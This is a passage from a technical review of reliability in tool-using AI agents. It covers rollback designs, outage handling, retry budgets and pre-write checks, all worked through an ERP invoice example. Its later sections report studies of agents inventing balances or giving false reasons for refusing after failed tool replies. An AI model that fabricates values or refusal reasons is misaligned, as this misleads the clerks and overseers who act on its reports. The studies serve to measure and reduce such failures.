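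If C₂ counted as complete only when the money came back, the strict reverse order would leave the wrong invoice in the books for weeks. A better definition of C₂ is sending the refund request and giving the case to a person, both of which take seconds. The ledger then shows the claim until the supplier settles it.

Changing the order of the steps avoids nearly all of this. If the agent updates the purchase order first, the refusal comes before any other step has run. If the update succeeds, the agent posts the invoice, then pays, then sends the email. If the bank refuses the payment, the only corrections needed are a reversal posting and removing the entry from the purchase order. After the payment, only the email remains, and the harness can retry it until it goes out. Changing the order doesn't help if the warehouse returns the goods a week later.

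### SagaLLM and Robust Agent Compensation

In an ordinary saga, programmers write each compensation in advance. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so the model or fixed code has to match each step with a compensation and find its inputs.

In *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025), language models draft a plan and the user approves it. The system then turns the plan into a saga with a compensation for each step. It logs each step's inputs, outputs and reasoning, and keeps a graph of the dependencies between steps. Separate validation agents check the work. If a step fails, SagaLLM uses the graph to select the compensations, runs them and replans the affected part.

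Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, leave the agent as it is and add a layer that logs every tool call. When a call fails, the layer does the following:

1. It retries if the error looks temporary, judging by the error code and a language model.
2. It asks a language model for an alternative tool and tries that.
3. If both fail, it reads the log, works out which calls depended on which, and compensates them in reverse order.
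4. It adds a report of all this to the agent's conversation.

RAC can take the compensation pairs from the developer's settings or from a label on the tool. A posting tool's label might name a reversal tool. If neither source provides them, RAC prompts the model for them.

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM and with a plain agent, which they tested with and without instructions to recover from failures. The plain agent succeeded in every run on five existing planning tasks, so those results mainly show differences in efficiency. On one of these tasks, SagaLLM used 238,000 tokens and made 137 compensations, while RAC used 9,000 tokens and made none. The table shows results for three harder tasks that the researchers added, with three runs per model. Each cell gives the number of successful runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, then with GPT-5.4.

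| Task | Plain agent | Agent told to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines fail temporarily | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Machines fail permanently | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings fails, so the agent must cancel the other two | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |

On the six tasks that the researchers ran with both models, RAC succeeded in 15 of 18 runs with each model. The agent with simple recovery instructions succeeded in 12 runs with one model and 13 with the other, while SagaLLM succeeded in 11 and 10, respectively. RAC therefore led the agent with recovery instructions by only two or three runs.

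The flight task most resembles invoice 7001, and every design failed it with GPT-5.4. In the Gemini runs, RAC's compensation count was 15, although undoing the first two bookings takes only two. Nobody has published results for this task with the strongest models of late 2026.

### Testing the criticism of SagaLLM

The most serious of Perera and colleagues' three criticisms of SagaLLM is that it relies on a language model to write the workflow's code, pick each compensation and find its inputs, any of which the model can get wrong. *POLAR* also describes SagaLLM's recovery as logic that a model generates. Chang and Geng's own account is less clear about whether a model chooses the compensations. They say the system defines a compensation for each step, and their travel example pairs steps in advance with simple compensations, such as cancelling a hotel under the hotel's policy. A company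 could have its programmers write these pairs without contradicting the design.

The same criticism applies to RAC as its developers tested it. By default, their experiments let the model find both the compensations and the inputs. They also tried pairs set by hand, which succeeded in every run on seven of the tasks. They report no such test on the flight bookings, so the experiments don't show whether fixed pairs would have solved the task where they were most needed. SagaLLM has one advantage, because it chooses compensations before the work starts and a person can review them. When RAC has to query the model, it does so during the rollback.

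Their second criticism is that unexpected errors send SagaLLM into expensive loops of replanning. In one run without limits, it went through ten rounds of planning, used 5 million tokens and made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations, each of which could be a posting in a ledger. Chang and Geng describe replanning only the affected part after a failure, and the user has to approve the new plan before any booking resumes. A user would probably have stopped the loop long before the tenth round. Perera and colleagues also had to repair SagaLLM's published code before it would run, and got no reply from its developers, so some of the looping may come from the repairs.

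They also say that SagaLLM cannot protect an existing agent that runs fixed code. This seems right, since SagaLLM builds its own workflow from a plan.

Chang and Geng's experiments can't settle the dispute, because "compensation" in them meant changing a schedule. No outside system had to reverse anything, and the results didn't include success rates. In March 2025, Chang and Geng gave four planning problems to four models and compared the schedules with what SagaLLM's design should achieve. In one problem, a traffic accident at 1:00 pm tripled driving times, and DeepSeek R1 then sent a driver to the airport at 1:00 who had already arrived there at 12:40. A log of completed steps should prevent that mistake.

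For invoices, fixed code should choose both the compensation and its inputs. Reversing invoice 7001 requires the document number returned by the original posting, and code can copy it from the action ledger every time. A model that searches a long conversation for the number may reverse somebody else's invoice. RAC's tool label names only the reversal tool, so the developer has to specify the inputs separately, or RAC will get them from the model.

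RAC also needs changes before it handles payments:

- **Missing compensations:** If RAC finds no compensation for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects. It would skip a payment with no cancellation tool and could still report a completed rollback. Perera and colleagues made this choice so that harmless operations such as printing would not raise errors. A company should instead label every write as one that can or cannot be offset, and send the second kind to a person.
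- **Failed compensations:** As published, the rollback stops at the first compensation that fails and reports the error. Any steps it had not yet reached stay in place.
- **Lost replies:** If a payment order times out, RAC may retry it or try a second payment tool, and either could pay the supplier twice. The harness should settle the outcome first, as after any other timeout.

### Holding effects back with Cordon

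*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime intended to make compensation unnecessary. The runtime applies an agent's file changes to a temporary copy, which the agent can read as if the changes were real. It holds messages and calls to outside services in an outbox. At the end, it checks the whole task, including which results each message draws on. It then either makes the changes permanent and sends the messages, or discards everything.

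This check can catch problems that no single call reveals. For example, an agent may read a log that contains a password, summarise it and post the summary to a chat channel, and each step looks reasonable by itself. In tests using DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 45 risky workflows that the researchers built, an agent without protection caused the harmful effect every time. Simplified versions of existing defences stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. When every approval was granted, Cordon increased the average task time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, including the wait for approval.

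In 15 trials of scripted failures, Cordon's rollback of file changes took a median of 4 milliseconds, left no stray changes and let the task resume every time. Resetting the files with Git, a common version-control tool, left a median of 73 differences, and the task could not resume in any trial. When Git's clean-up command was added, the task could resume in 12 of 15 trials.

An ERP ledger is harder to handle, because Cordon can't make a temporary copy of it. If the posting of invoice 7001 waits in the outbox, the ERP system assigns it no document number, so the agent can't refer to one in the payment order. The agent also can't find out whether the purchasing system will refuse the invoice, because that system hasn't received it yet. So a company can hold back the email, and often the payment, but it still needs compensations for the postings in between.

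After a crash, Cordon won't resend a message that may have gone out unless there is evidence that the first attempt did not complete. If the crash interrupted a command, a person has to review the task. Once an effect has left the outbox, Cordon keeps a record for whoever has to compensate for it.

### Discarding failed attempts with Agentic Transaction

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) divides an agent's work into small units. In each unit, the agent explores the data, runs code and validates the result. If validation fails, the system removes the attempt from the files and the agent's memory, then retries up to twice.

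One of the validation signals is a confidence score. For an output of *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, it is

exp((log *p*₁ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*).

A small separate model computes the score for a piece of code with and without the evidence from the exploration. If the evidence hardly changes the score, the code probably isn't based on it, and the system retries.

On KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks, the system scored 74.6% with the model Qwen3.5-397B, while Anthropic's Claude Code harness scored 64.0% with the same model. With the stronger GLM-5.2, the scores were closer, at 77.4% and 74.2%. In one subject area, the score fell from 90.0% to 78.3% when failed attempts stayed in the files and memory.

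Sun and colleagues define their transactions to include compensation for outside effects, but these tasks only involved analysing files. Forgetting a failed attempt is safe when the system can restore everything the attempt touched. But if the attempt posted invoice 7001, an agent that forgets the attempt may well post the invoice again. RAC reports the failure and the rollback to the agent, which is safer for ledgers.

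### Paying for losses that nobody can reverse

If the supplier keeps the 12,400 euros, no technical design will recover the company's money. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, a scheme to cover such losses much as insurers and escrow services do elsewhere. Lichtenberg's *Fortune* article *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (2026) reported on the proposal.

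The standard treats the agent's fee separately from the customer's money. A third party holds the fee until an evaluator confirms the result. If the agent needs the customer's money before anybody can check the outcome, an underwriter can cover the loss for a premium and may require the agent's provider to post collateral. In the paper's example, a customer asks an agent to change 10 US dollars into Canadian dollars. The provider's fee is 2 dollars, the premium is 20 cents and the collateral is 1 dollar. The underwriter pays for losses from a covered failure, up to the policy's limit. If the provider refuses to post collateral, the job goes ahead only if the customer accepts the whole risk.

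The premium is hard to set. A fair premium is at least the probability of a loss times its size, so 20 cents on 10 dollars would roughly match a 2% chance of losing everything. At that rate, insuring invoice 7001 would cost 248 euros, probably more than paying a clerk to process it. If the agent lost the full amount once in 10,000 invoices, the fair premium would be 1.24 euros. The paper gives no method for estimating this probability, and its simulation assumes the risk figures. Lichtenberg reports that the researchers consider pricing the real bottleneck. Two of the seven researchers work at t54, the start-up that publishes the standard's code, so they have an interest in its adoption.

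The standard also assumes that a customer hires an agent from a provider. A company that runs its own agent has no provider to post collateral and would need to find an insurer itself. It would also have to define failure carefully, because an evaluator who checked only the bank's receipt for invoice 7001 would see the right amount going to the right account and reject the claim. The agreement would have to require that the goods were still in the warehouse when the agent paid.

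## Acting while a system is offline

A reversal posting, like any other write, has to wait if the ERP system is offline. The agent or its harness can retry, queue the work, use another source, or stop and tell the user. The right choice depends mainly on how long the outage will last and what the work is for.

An agent runs into outages more often than any single system has them, because it depends on several systems at once. Suppose the task for invoice 7001 needs the ERP system, the bank, the purchasing system, the email service and the company that provides the model, and each is available 99.5% of the time. If they fail independently, the share of time when all five are available is

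0.995⁵ ≈ 0.975,

or 97.5%. In a 30-day month, each system is down for about 3.6 hours, but at least one of the five is down for about 18 hours. The total is lower if outages share a cause, such as a failed network link, because they then overlap.

If the harness had already sent a write when the outage began, it is unclear whether the write succeeded, so the rules for timeouts apply. The agent has more options for work that the harness has not yet sent.

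### Five kinds of outage

| Outage | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Brief fault, such as a restart or an overloaded server | A few calls fail, then calls succeed again | Retry a few times, with growing delays |
| Long outage | Every call fails for minutes or hours | Stop retrying, queue work that can wait, and tell the user |
| Planned closure, such as a batch window | The system refuses calls or changes at a time its operators announced | Queue until the reopening time, or tell the user if that is too late |
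| Stale copy that still answers | Replies look normal, but the data have stopped changing | Read from it if old data will do, state their age, and base no write on them |
| Outage of the model's provider | The back-end systems work, but the harness gets errors from the model | Retry, switch to a model the company has tested, or hand over to a person |

A brief fault and a long outage begin with the same error, so the harness can only tell them apart by waiting. Planned downtime may look the same too, since web services often return 503 ("Service Unavailable") for both overload and maintenance. The harness therefore needs the operators' schedule of planned downtime. If the ERP system accepts no postings between 22:00 and 04:00, the harness should wait until 04:00 to retry, since earlier attempts will fail.

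During an outage, it is usually acceptable for an agent to read from another source but rarely to write to one. The payment file in the first section's example still accepted changes during the outage, but using it led to a payment with no invoice in the ledger. A company should list the permitted substitutes for each tool in advance and exclude any file that bypasses the ledger.

A stale copy of the data is harder to notice than an outage. Many companies run reports from a second copy of the database, which may keep returning results after the main system has stopped sending it changes. An agent that searches this copy for invoice 7001 won't find a posting made since the last update, and may post the invoice again. The connector should attach the time of the last update to each reply, so that the agent can tell the clerk that a supplier's balance was correct at 14:10.

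When the model's provider is offline, the agent isn't running and can't explain the problem, so the harness needs a prepared message for the clerk. The harness can still reconcile the action ledger because ordinary code does that. The company should test any substitute model before switching to it, since models differed widely in how often they duplicated a write in Li's Limbo experiment.

### How well agents recognise a lasting fault

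An agent that could tell a passing fault from a lasting one would need little help from the harness. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *When Tools Fail* with ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. They ran each task without faults and with four kinds of fault. The tool returned either an error or a plausible but wrong reply, either on the first call only or on every call. Passing errors had codes such as 503, and lasting ones had codes such as 403 (access forbidden) or 410 (removed).

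The researchers gave nine models either a standard prompt or one that warned of tool failures and told the agent to stop if there was no way to complete a required step. The table shows the percentage of tasks that three of the stronger models completed correctly when the tool returned an error.

| Model | No fault | Passing error, standard prompt | Passing error, with warning | Lasting error, standard prompt | Lasting error, with warning |
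|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 49.0 | 75.5 | 27.0 | 39.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 | 59.8 | 65.3 | 30.0 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.8 | 68.0 | 71.3 | 34.8 | 46.8 |

With the warning, all three models did nearly as well on tasks with passing errors as on tasks with no fault. Lasting errors remained difficult, particularly in tasks with no substitute tool, where the agent should have stopped and reported the error. With the standard prompt, Claude did this in 6% of those tasks, Gemini in 9% and DeepSeek in 5%. The warning raised these figures to 21%, 60% and 39%. The standard prompt, like many real instructions to agents, said to complete every part of the task, which probably explains some of the failures to stop.

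The agents did even worse with wrong replies, which are more like a stale copy than an ordinary outage. Even with the warning, the nine models on average recovered from 81% of temporary errors but only about 28% of temporary wrong replies. When the faults were lasting, they recovered from 38% of errors and about 18% of wrong replies.

ToolMaze counts a switch to an equivalent tool as a recovery. That suits weather services, but an accounts department has few truly equivalent tools. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) also reports a flaw in the software that ran the agents. When a model requested several tool calls in one reply, the software ran only the first but kept the whole reply in the conversation, so the other calls appeared to have run. This may have lowered some of the published scores by an unknown amount.

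A larger model may not solve the problem. Among the six open-weight models in ToolMaze, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 percentage points on tasks without faults, but only about 5 points in recovery from faults. The ratio between these gains is imprecise because there are only six models and they differ in much besides size.

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) more directly compared two versions of gpt-oss, an open-weight model, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. A program between the agent and its MCP tools could return errors or delay, drop or corrupt replies. The mix of faults came from discussions of failures in 1,774 public MCP projects, and 91% of the faults in that mix were lasting. Each version ran on 25 tasks in three harnesses, three times in each of three conditions (without the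 program, with the program idle, and with faults), for a total of 1,350 runs.

Another model graded the results. The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 out of 10 without faults to 3.23 with them. The larger model kept no greater share of its fault-free score than the smaller one, although the margin of error allows a modest difference either way. With faults, 91.1% of the larger model's runs finished without a timeout or crash, compared with 95.6% of the smaller model's. About half of that gap was also present without faults.

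Much of the fall in score was unavoidable, because in most runs a lasting fault affected every tool from the first call and no agent could have completed the task properly. The grading also penalised honesty, since an agent that reported a map service as unavailable and offered to try another approach scored zero. The results provide almost no evidence about brief faults, because only 9 of the 1,905 faults that occurred were passing or intermittent.

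The agents' behaviour after a failure is more informative than their scores. Iannillo and colleagues read the larger model's reasoning in one harness and found no case in which it worked out whether a fault was temporary or persistent. It usually suspected that its own parameters were wrong and tried different ones. In another harness, after every tool had rejected its calls, an agent wrote "maybe still can try?" and retried until it ran out of turns. In 38 of the 450 runs with faults, the agent called the same failing tool at least three times in a row, and the longest series had 12 retries.

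Both gpt-oss versions and all nine ToolMaze models are weaker than the best models of December 2026, which may recognise a lasting fault more often. But even a capable model can't infer from a single 503 whether the ERP system will be back in a second or in a few days. The harness can measure how long requests from all its agents have been failing, so it should judge whether the outage is likely to last and tell the model.

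### Retries, budgets and circuit breakers

For a brief fault, the usual method is exponential backoff with random delay. Before retry number *n*, the harness waits for a random time between zero and

min(*M*, *b* × 2ⁿ⁻¹),

where *b* is the first limit and *M* is the longest delay allowed. If *b* is one second and *M* is 60 seconds, the limits for the first four retries are 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds. The doubling gives the system time to recover. The randomness prevents agents from retrying in step. If 200 agents lose their connection at the same moment and all retry exactly one second later, the system gets 200 requests at once just as it restarts. If the system's reply states how long to wait, the harness should wait at least that long.

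Retries also multiply when several layers make them. Suppose the connector's client library makes three attempts at each call it receives, the harness makes three attempts at each call from the model, and the model itself tries three times. A single intended request can then become

3 × 3 × 3 = 27

calls to a system that is already struggling, while the model sees only three errors. Because some client libraries retry by default, this can happen without anyone having planned it. The remedy is to retry in one layer and have the others pass the error on. For a write, that layer must be one that can repeat it safely.

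A retry budget limits the total number of retries. It sets one limit for each task, such as three retries, and another for all agents together, such as 10% of normal traffic. With that 10% limit, a system that normally receives 1,000 calls a minute would get at most 1,100 during an outage, compared with up to 27,000 if three layers of software each tried every call three times.

A circuit breaker stops the calls altogether once an outage looks lasting. It is a small piece of code, shared by all agents that use a system, with three states:

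1. **Closed.** Calls go through as normal, and the breaker counts failures.
2. **Open.** After, say, five failures in a row, the breaker rejects every call immediately without contacting the system.
3. **Half-open.** After a set time, perhaps a minute, the breaker lets one test call through. If it succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the breaker opens again.

The test call should be a harmless read, not an attempt to post invoice 7001. A refusal because the accounting period is closed should not count as a failure, since the system is working and has returned a clear response. The breaker's error message should also be specific, such as "The ERP system has been unreachable since 16:02; do not retry", because the agents in the MCP study failed to work this out themselves.

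A harness can go further and choose a different response for each type of failure. Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, tested a "self-healing orchestrator", a control layer that does the following:

1. It detects a failure and classifies its likely cause.
2. It selects a response under a fixed budget, such as a delayed retry after a timeout or corrected arguments after a rejected call.
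3. It checks the result. If it can't recover within the budget, it returns a reduced result, hands over or stops.

On 100 simulated tasks, it completed 98.8%, compared with 94.5% for plain retries and 93.8% for replanning the whole task after each failure. The advantage was greatest when the budget allowed only one recovery attempt:

| Recovery attempts allowed | Self-healing | Plain retries | Replanning |
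|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.0% | 85.3% | 88.2% |
| 2 | 97.8% | 93.8% | 94.3% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 96.7% | 97.8% |
| 5 | 100.0% | 99.2% | 99.3% |

These results support matching the response to the failure, but they are weaker evidence about outages. The main experiment used no language model, and each attempt in the simulation had a fresh chance of a fault. Almost any method succeeds under those conditions if it can retry enough times, but when an ERP system is down all afternoon, every retry during that time will fail. Self-healing was also weakest on the two faults closest to an outage, with 79.3% success after timeouts and 75.3% when a tool was unavailable. A small test with a live model showed no difference in final success because all three methods completed all their tasks.

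### Queueing work and telling the user

When the breaker opens, the harness can queue invoice 7001, most naturally in the action ledger, where the entry keeps the status "intended". The entry also needs an expiry time and the facts that the decision to post depended on, such as an open purchase order.

An entry should expire when its approval lapses or when a person would need to step in if the posting hasn't happened, whichever comes first. If the payment job starts at 22:00, an expiry at 21:00 leaves the accounts department an hour to arrange an urgent payment or warn the supplier. The harness must tell a person when an entry expires, and should hand over the original request, the start time of the outage and confirmation that it never sent the request.

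If the clerk then decides to post the invoice by hand, somebody has to cancel the queued entry first. Otherwise the harness may post the invoice again when the system comes back online.

What the agent may truthfully tell the clerk depends on where the request is:

| Where the request is | What the agent may say |
|---|---|
| In the harness's own queue | "Invoice 7001 is waiting to be sent. It is not in the ledger." |
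| In the ERP system's queue, with a receipt | "The ERP system has accepted invoice 7001 but has not yet posted it." |
| In the ledger, with a confirmed document number | "Invoice 7001 is posted", with the number |

"Accepted, not yet posted" is true only if the ERP system has acknowledged the request. A clerk also needs to know the consequence, so a good message adds that tonight's payment job will not include the invoice unless it is posted before 22:00. The agent should not proceed with steps that depend on the posting, such as emailing the supplier that the money is coming. The agent's session may end before the outcome is known, so the harness has to send the final message.

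### When the queue drains

Delays continue after an outage ends because the queued work takes time to clear. Suppose a company makes 200 postings an hour and its ERP system is offline for ten hours, leaving 2,000 postings in the queue. If the system can then process 300 an hour while 200 new ones keep arriving, the queue shrinks by 100 an hour and takes 20 hours to clear. The harness should release the queue at a steady rate, with urgent work first, and keep related requests in order so that a cancellation doesn't arrive before the order it cancels.

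In 2012, the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) group had a severe backlog of batch jobs, with no AI involved. According to the *Final Notice* (2014) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), on 17 June staff upgraded the batch-scheduling software for NatWest and Ulster Bank. They removed the upgrade two days later after problems appeared. The older version was incompatible with the upgraded one, and many jobs failed to appear in the queues. Staff reloaded them by hand, but by 21 June Ulster Bank was more than a day behind. The next day's batch started before the current one had finished, the two interfered with each other, and the backlog grew.

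Cash machines mostly kept working but showed out-of-date balances, because transactions were missing or duplicated. Some customers could not withdraw their money, and others risked overdrawing their accounts. The failure affected at least 6.5 million customers in the UK, and most of Ulster Bank's systems did not recover until 10 July. The FCA fined the banks £42 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined them another £14 million (PRA, 2014). RBS has since given its brands four separate schedulers, so that one failure is less likely to spread (RBS, 2014). A company with many agents could likewise give payments their own queue, so that a backlog of routine updates doesn't delay them.

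A queued request can also become outdated before the harness sends it. By then, the manager's approval may have expired, the price may have changed, or another payment may have used up the balance. A valid idempotency key only prevents invoice 7001 from being posted twice, so it won't stop a first posting that is no longer correct.

### Checking again just before the write

The harness should therefore check each request again before releasing it, but a check that is too strict will block work that is still safe. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured both the release of unsafe requests and the blocking of safe ones, using a test system called ShiftGuard.

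Suppose the agent read the purchase order for invoice 7001 at version 17, and the order is at version 18 when the queue drains. Somebody may have cancelled the order, or only corrected a telephone number. Three kinds of check treat this differently:

- A **whole-database check** allows the write only if nothing in the database has changed since the agent read it.
- A **version check** allows it only if the purchase order is still at version 17.
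- A **condition check** ignores version numbers and tests the facts that matter: the order is open, the approval stands and nobody has posted the invoice.

ShiftGuard applied such checks to 16 operations in a PostgreSQL database, such as restarting a job or granting an access right. A second program changed data between the agent's read and its write, which sometimes made the write unsafe. Each method went through 3,520 scripted trials, 1,600 of which had a harmless change.

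| Method | Unsafe writes, all trials | Safe writes blocked, after a harmless change | Safely completed, all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Check first, then write separately | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Whole-database check | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version check | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Condition check | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The last three methods check and write in a single database statement, so the data can't change between the two steps. The separate check did no better than no check because ShiftGuard deliberately made the change between the check and the write. When changes came at random moments, the separate check led to unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts, while writing without a check did so in 66% of attempts in one busy configuration. An old ERP system may not be able to combine the two steps, but rereading the data immediately before posting is still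 well worth doing.

The 80% figure follows from the choice of test cases, because a version check blocks the write after any change to the record, and 80% of the harmless changes altered the record. In the trials with random timing and many other programs running, the version check wrongly blocked 4.8% of attempts when 10% of the changes were harmless, and 45.5% when 70% were. When a request waits overnight, there is more time for such changes to occur.

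A condition check catches only the hazards its list of conditions covers. Zheng and colleagues tried five hazards that the list omitted, including an expired approval and an exhausted quota, and the condition check allowed the unsafe write in every trial. The version check caught three of the five, including the expired approval, but it caught that one only because the expiry changed the record in the test. Real approvals often expire without changing any record, so the expiry time has to be an explicit condition.

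Some conditions depend on other records. For example, a payment block may be stored with the supplier instead of the invoice. In ShiftGuard, adding a second table to the condition caught completed changes but, in all 100 trials, missed a change still in progress. The check became reliable when both programs had to take the same lock first. A similar problem arises when a separate service confirms the approval before the write, because someone may revoke the approval in between.

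The harness should also record the version number itself. In a test of three small models that produced 3,456 requests, 4.9% of the trials ended in an unsafe write when the check used the version number the model supplied, and none did when it used the number the software had recorded. One of the models, Phi-4-mini, gave a different version from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its requests.

After a correct block, the agent may simply try again. In 1,839 cases where no retry was safe, the wording of the message made a large difference to four small models:

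| What the message contained | Agents that tried the write again |
|---|---|
| The version has changed, with data from a possibly outdated copy | 48.2% |
| The version has changed, with the current data | 26.6% |
| A condition has failed, with the current data | 5.2% |
| Which condition failed and its current value | 1.6% |

Larger models would probably retry less often after the vaguer messages, but the specific message takes no extra effort to provide. For invoice 7001, it might read, "Not posted. The approval expired at 18:00." The check must stay in the code that performs the write, because some agents retried even after the best message.

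## Invented data after a failed or incomplete reply

A check just before a write protects the ledger, but people also act on an agent's answers. If the clerk asks how much the company owes a supplier and the agent gives a figure it never obtained, the clerk may approve a payment of that amount. An agent fabricates when it states a value as fact without a tool reply that supports it. This happens most often after an unsignalled failure, which is a reply marked as successful even though the requested data are missing, corrupted or wrong.

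### Four wrong answers to one balance query

Suppose the company owes the supplier of invoice 7001 a total of 33,800 euros. The clerk asks for this balance, and the tool returns no usable number. The agent can then go wrong in four ways:

| Kind of answer | What the tool returned | What the agent tells the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Invented value | An empty field | "The balance is 41,820 euros." |
| Corrupted value passed on as real | The characters #Zx!! | "The balance is #Zx!!." |
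| Missing data read as zero | An empty field | "The balance is 0 euros." |
| False reason for refusing | The characters #Zx!! | "I am not allowed to access account balances." |

An honest agent would report that the account service returned no readable balance.

A clerk can see that #Zx!! isn't a number, but a program that processes the agent's answer might not detect the error. A false balance of zero is harder to catch because the company owes many suppliers nothing. The false refusal hides the fault, since the clerk will probably ask for wider access rights while the tool stays broken.

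An empty reply can also be correct, because a working tool returns an empty list when there are no transactions. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama 3 models tool replies that were marked as successful but contained an empty list, an empty field, an unknown error code or a record with only an identifier. In 56.6% of the 396 valid runs, the agent treated the reply as a real result. This figure overstates how often the models were at fault, because Singh counted "no transactions found" as a fabrication even after an empty list. An agent can't tell a search that found nothing from a search that failed unless the tool replies differently in each case.

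False reasons for refusing appeared in one of the 396 runs. After Singh added an instruction to prioritise privacy and data security, they appeared in 15 of 380 runs (3.95%). Nine of the 15 concerned medical records and none concerned financial tools, so a balance query seems unlikely to produce a false reason. A company that uses such an instruction can log each refusal next to the tool's reply, as Singh recommends, and have staff review refusals that followed an empty or malformed reply.

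### How the success flag changes the answer

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,024 questions about fictional internal systems for *Fabrication After Tool Failure*. The questions cover 16 areas, such as banking and stock control, and eight types of failure, with eight questions for each combination. Each asks for an exact value that the model could get only from a tool. The harness forced the model to call the tool, returned an unusable reply, and gave the same reply to every retry, so the only correct answer was to report the failure.

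The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a larger Gemini model graded the answers. The system prompt instructed the agent to base its answer on the value the tool returned. The main results cover 688 of the questions. In the other 336, the tool did not offer the requested field, so an agent that gave this as its reason for refusing was correct.

Of the 688 answers, 97 (14.10%) were dishonest, meaning that the agent fabricated a value or gave a false reason for refusing. Almost all of them were fabrications. The rate depended heavily on whether the tool marked its reply as an error:

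| What the tool returned | Marked as | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | Error | 0.0% |
| Timeout | Error | 0.0% |
| Reply cut off before the value | Success | 3.5% |
| No data | Success | 8.1% |
| Reply without the requested field | Success | 14.0% |
| Outdated or expired value | Success | 18.6% |
| Corrupted value | Success | 23.3% |
| Value replaced by [REDACTED] | Success | 45.3% |

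The 45.3% includes answers such as "The balance is [REDACTED]", which would mislead few clerks. The 18.6% for outdated values is more worrying, because an old balance looks just like a current one. Across all the prompts tested, only one answer in 5,111 gave a value and warned the user that it was doubtful.

When the researchers removed the instruction to rely on the tool, the fabrication rate fell only to 10.17%. With the standard prompts of three frameworks for building agents, the rate ranged from 12.06% for smolagents to 24.67% for CrewAI, although the CrewAI test used a slightly different procedure. None of the nine framework prompts they examined included instructions for handling a tool failure. The operator's prompt also increased fabrication in three other models, by 6 to 17 percentage points. All of these models are much less capable than the best models of December 2026.

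### A required status line

Sethi and colleagues then added an instruction to the operator's prompt that required the model to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering. The model had to choose FAILED "whenever the tool did not return a usable value for what was asked". The instruction's examples included an empty result, a redacted placeholder and unreadable text. Dishonest answers fell from 97 (14.10%) to 6 (0.87%).

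Two other instructions told the model to verify the reply but did not name an alternative to answering. With these, 4.51% and 6.54% of answers were still dishonest. The researchers conclude that a model needs a named failure state to report instead of a value. This is plausible, though the status instruction also lists most of the failure types in the test, which may have helped.

The same instruction worked less well in the three framework prompts. It reduced dishonest answers from 28.29% to 6.09% with CrewAI on half of the subject areas, from 13.41% to 3.56% with LlamaIndex, and from 12.06% to 5.81% with smolagents.

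The harness can read the status line with a simple text search. Answers marked FAILED were honest at least 99.69% of the time. The model fabricated in nearly half of the answers where it left the line out, so the harness should reject any answer without it. The harness should also replace the text after FAILED with a fixed message, because a few answers had the correct status above a false explanation.

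Every tool reply in this benchmark was unusable, so the results can't show how often the instruction would make a model reject a good balance. A company should measure that before relying on the instruction.

### Missing rows in real files and databases

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave agents longer tasks on real software. The agents read files, queried SQLite databases, called a local web server and ran shell commands. There were 30 tasks, with a minimum of two to seven tool calls depending on the task, and each had another route to the correct answer if the first one failed. The researchers injected nine kinds of fault, and a separate model compared every final answer with the known result.

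Over 2,100 runs with faults, agents gave the correct answer in 45.6%, failed honestly in 37.1% and fabricated in 17.3%. The four models differed a lot:

| Model | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

Claude Haiku was correct almost as often as DeepSeek but invented data more than three times as often. A company that compares models only by the share of tasks they complete would miss this difference.

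Partial data caused the most fabrication, at 38.3%. Corrupted output came next at 16.4%, and a locked database caused the least, at 6.1%. In one run, a tool returned half of the rows in a table, and the agent added them up and reported total revenue "across all rows" of 32,000 dollars. The correct total was 48,750 dollars. The true rate for partial data is probably higher, because in 84 of the partial-data runs the fault changed nothing, for example when the tool had only one row to return.

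To test whether the content of the reply was responsible, the researchers kept the task and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned:

| Reply | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| An explicit refusal | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

The refusal more than halved fabrication. It also led to more correct answers, presumably because agents that knew the first source had failed then used another.

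After receiving partial or corrupted data, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs. They mostly accepted the first reply and built the answer on it, which the researchers call "silent ingestion". These results suggest that fabrication does not usually result from many failed retries.

### Why truncation was nearly harmless in one study and worst in the other

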